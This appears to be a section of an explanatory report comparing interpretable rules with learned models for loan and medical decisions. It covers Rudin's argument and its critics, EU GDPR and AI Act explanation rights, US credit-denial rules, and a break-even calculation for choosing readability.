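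Logistic regression, the most accurate model, adds up weighted facts about the applicant and converts the total into a probability. It is harder to use by hand than a tree, but it isn't a black box either, because a loan officer can see every weight.

The data are also limited to loans that the lender granted. Nobody knows how the applicants it refused would have behaved, so the figures may not hold for everyone who applies.

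### Use a learned model to improve the rule

A lender doesn't have to choose one model for the whole job. Gadzinski and Castello used their neural networks to find weaknesses in the tree, then changed the tree by hand:

1. They built a tree that asked about time in the current job, previous defaults, type of job, home ownership and savings.
2. They trained ten neural networks on the same five facts.
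3. They varied one or two facts at a time and plotted the networks' average predicted risk of default.
4. They moved the question about type of job to the end, because it seemed to matter least.
5. They added questions where two facts worked together.

The original tree approved everyone with more than five years in their job. But the networks predicted that, at five years, an applicant with a previous default was about twice as likely to default as one without. The new tree therefore checks for previous defaults when an applicant has between five and ten years in the job. It also requires some savings before it approves an applicant at the last question.

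The added questions are part of the tree, so its log remains a built-in explanation. If a plot misrepresents the networks, the lender may add a useless question, but the log will still be faithful.

The changes raised accuracy by four percentage points, mostly because the tree approved more people. It also missed more defaulters. The original tree refused 63.5% of them, the reordered tree 36.4%, and the version with extra questions 41.9%. A lender that approved everyone would have been right 71% of the time. The method is still promising, but the lender should choose the added questions by their effect on cost.

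Another mixed design uses a readable rule for clear cases and sends the rest to a learned model or a person. A hospital could use the tree when the electrocardiogram is plainly abnormal and the network for less certain patients. The record should then state which system decided, because a doctor can trust a log of the tree's recommendation in a way that she can't trust an explanation of the network.

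### The case for using only interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and build interpretable models instead. Her argument can be set out as six premises:

1. If an explanation matched a model completely, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original.
2. A separate explanation that is simpler than the model must therefore differ from it somewhere.
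3. Readers usually can't tell where, so they may rely on the explanation in a case where it is wrong.
4. In a high-stakes decision, that mistake can cause serious harm.
5. An interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes.
6. Developers can usually build an interpretable model that is about as accurate as the black box.

The first two premises don't fully support the third, because an explanation can leave things out without being wrong. "The model would have approved this loan if the applicant had earned €10,000 more" describes very little of the model's behaviour, but the bank can check it by running the model once. The argument is stronger against surrogates and LIME, which approximate the model's behaviour across many cases and can be wrong about any of them.

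Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that an inexact explanation can still be useful. Scientists learn from idealized models that are literally false, and patients rely on doctors whose explanations don't describe the mental process behind a diagnosis. The comparison with doctors is limited because a patient can question a doctor further and a medical board can hold the doctor responsible.

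Experiments on whether explanations mislead their readers have had mixed results. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists using a learned model to look for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. Experts with these explanations were more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. But Hatherley and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations increased over-reliance or made joint decisions worse.

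The explanation helped, perhaps because the radiologists could look at the highlighted area and judge for themselves whether it contained a lesion. A SHAP score of 0.6 for "referring clinic" gives a doctor nothing similar to check in the patient.

The fifth premise is true of faithfulness but not of understanding or justification. The code of the packing program c14 described its steps exactly, but readers still had to run experiments to find out what it did.

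Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, accept much of the criticism of post-hoc explanations but question the sixth premise. They object that such explanations are not unique, do not give the actual reasons for a decision, and come after the decision, so people can't safely use them to plan or to decide whether anyone deserves blame. But they think that in medicine and some other fields, an interpretable model will sometimes be less accurate. They would rather regulators face that trade-off openly than assume that explanations remove it.

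Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for decisions based on a table of facts, such as most loan decisions, where a readable model often performs about as well as an unreadable one. It is much weaker for medical images. If a hospital rejected an accurate image model because there was no readable alternative, it might harm more patients than a misleading explanation would.

### Trust based on testing

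A patient might reasonably care more about whether a system works than about how it reached a recommendation. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) argues that trust in a prediction model should come from rigorous validation and from studies of how the model affects medical decisions.

The paper also warns that people tend to read explanations as statements about causes. Suppose a model gives patients with asthma a low risk score because they usually receive more intensive care. A doctor who sees in an explanation that asthma lowers the score might conclude that asthma protects patients, or might reject an accurate model because the explanation conflicts with medical knowledge. A doctor whose opinion matches the explanation may become too confident in both.

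Heuristics also have to be validated first, because a faithful log of a bad rule does not help anyone. When a system recommends an action, the best test is a trial that compares patients treated with and without the system.

But a trial only measures average performance, while an explanation can help people check individual decisions. If a network sends 95 of 100 patients to the right bed, an explanation can help a nurse identify the other five. It can also help a refused loan applicant find out whether the lender used the wrong income figure.

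Hatherley and colleagues take a similar view of what explanations can do. They reject the idea that one solution will deal with every problem caused by black boxes, and suggest combining post-hoc explanations with information about a system's design, training data, reliability and known weaknesses. What to include depends on the reader:

| Need | What to provide |
|---|---|
| A manager wants to know whether to adopt the system | Validation and a trial; an explanation adds little |
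| A developer is looking for faults | Post-hoc explanations as leads, followed by direct tests |
| A nurse has to catch wrong recommendations | Whichever explanation improved decisions in an experiment with nurses |
| An applicant wants a different result | A tested counterfactual with changes the applicant can make |
| An applicant disputes the decision | The facts and rule that the organization used, preferably from a log |
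| A regulator suspects discrimination | Access to run the model, with the records needed to reproduce past decisions |

A readable procedure has a large advantage if most readers are in the fifth row, but only a small one if nobody outside the development team will read the explanations.

### Explanations required by EU data protection law

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in Case C-203/22 that the customer was entitled to an explanation. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

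The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The data protection blog datenschutz notizen quotes the court's interpretation of this phrase as "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The company must present them concisely and intelligibly.

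A short log fits the words "actually applied" better than a surrogate does. But a log of 78,000 roster swaps would also be inadequate, because under the judgment neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step counts as intelligible. The court suggests that a company could instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company with a learned model can do this with counterfactuals, provided it checks them on the model itself.

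A company can't avoid the duty simply by calling its method a trade secret. According to CDBF's legal commentary *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the company can give the protected information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

Before the ruling, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. The ruling largely settles that question but leaves open how accurate an approximate explanation has to be. A customer could argue, for example, that SHAP scores are neither a procedure nor a principle the company applied.

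### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act has its own right to explanation in Article 86 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). A person can ask the organization that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

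The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education and access to essential services. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

Article 86 of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed other parts of the Act, which will apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. The postponed parts include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms. According to a working paper from the Council of the European Union, written while the change was still a proposal, no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. Article 86 is therefore formally in force but probably has no practical effect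 until December 2027.

Some systems may remain exempt for longer. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces a provision that generally exempts high-risk systems already in use before the new date, unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

According to an article published by AlgoSoc, Article 86 may have limited practical impact alongside the GDPR right. It applies only to high-risk systems, and only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. It could still matter when a loan officer makes the final decision after reading a model's recommendation, because the GDPR right concerns automated decisions. The bank would then have to explain both the model and how the officer used its recommendation.

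A simple heuristic may fall outside Article 86, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The checkpoint tree would therefore probably not count as AI, though a tree computed from data might. The GDPR has no exception for rules written by people.

### Reasons for credit denial in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to explain why they refused an applicant credit. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires them to give the specific principal reasons, so a lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

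Where the law requires explanations, a lender can still use a neural network if it can identify accurately why the network refused the applicant, because the law requires reasons and does not prescribe a type of model. INSEAD Knowledge therefore goes too far when it concludes that readable models are the only option. However, post-hoc methods often fail to identify the actual reasons, as Babic and Cohen point out.

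A readable rule makes it easier to tell an applicant why a loan was refused. If a tree refuses an applicant because of a recent default and a lack of savings, the lender can remove any irrelevant conditions from the path and report the rest. With a neural network, the reasons given in the refusal letter can depend on the explanation method, and the top-ranked feature may be one that could not have changed the decision. Before sending the letter, the lender should therefore replace the facts it names with those of a typical approved applicant and check that the model's decision changes.

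| Legal duty | Explanation from a readable procedure | Explanation from a learned model | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Case C-203/22 | A short log in ordinary language | A tested counterfactual, with the data used and the main principles of the assessment | Whether attributions or surrogates are ever enough |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A log and an account of how staff used the result | Tested reasons and an account of how staff used the output | How much detail "main elements" requires |
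| US credit law | The facts on the path that led to refusal, without irrelevant conditions | Reasons from attributions or counterfactuals, tested on the model | Which method identifies the principal reasons |

### Calculate the break-even point

If both systems are lawful and the learned one performs better, the organization has to decide whether readability is worth the difference. Suppose a company makes 10,000 decisions a year. A learned policy is worth 100 per decision and a readable rule is worth 98.5, so the rule costs the company 15,000 a year. If a serious error costs 500, the rule breaks even when its readability lets staff catch 30 more errors a year:

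errors needed = number of decisions × (value of learned policy − value of rule) / cost of an error

= 10,000 × 1.5 / 500 = 30

The values of 100 and 98.5 must come from tests without staff corrections, or the company would count the benefit of readability twice. The 30 errors must also be in addition to those that staff would catch using the learned policy and its explanations.

The result changes with other costs and with the size of the gap:

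| Assumption | Calculation | Additional errors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 15,000 / 500 | 30 |
| Producing and testing explanations for the learned policy costs 6,000 a year | (15,000 − 6,000) / 500 | 18 |
| Staff also wrongly overrule the readable rule 20 more times, losing 100 each time | (15,000 + 2,000) / 500 | 34 |
| The true gap is 2.5 per decision | 25,000 / 500 | 50 |

Catching 30 more errors a year may be hard, even though they are only 0.3% of the company's decisions. If each system makes 200 serious errors a year and staff catch 50 of the learned policy's, they would have to catch 80 of the rule's. The company can't assume that they will, because in the apartment experiments, people who could see a model's formula were less likely to correct its worst predictions. A pilot in which staff review both systems' recommendations, including some known errors, would give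 a better estimate of how many they would catch.

The choice also depends on the number of decisions. At a million decisions a year, the same gap costs 1.5 million, and staff would have to catch 3,000 more errors. Few companies have enough people to review that many recommendations. A learned policy is therefore easier to justify for high-volume decisions with small individual stakes, such as scheduling jobs in a data centre. A readable rule is more likely to be the better choice when decisions are fewer, each error is expensive and someone already checks every case.

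Some benefits of readability don't fit into the calculation. A patient may deserve an honest reason for a delayed operation even if giving it saves no money. A hospital can make such reasons a minimum requirement, then choose the system with the best results among those that meet it.

If the learned model is the better choice, the company should keep running the readable rule in the background on the same cases. The rule can take over if the model fails, and comparing their results shows whether the model still does better. A model trained on old data may lose its advantage when customers or prices change, and the company can then repeat the calculation with the new figures.
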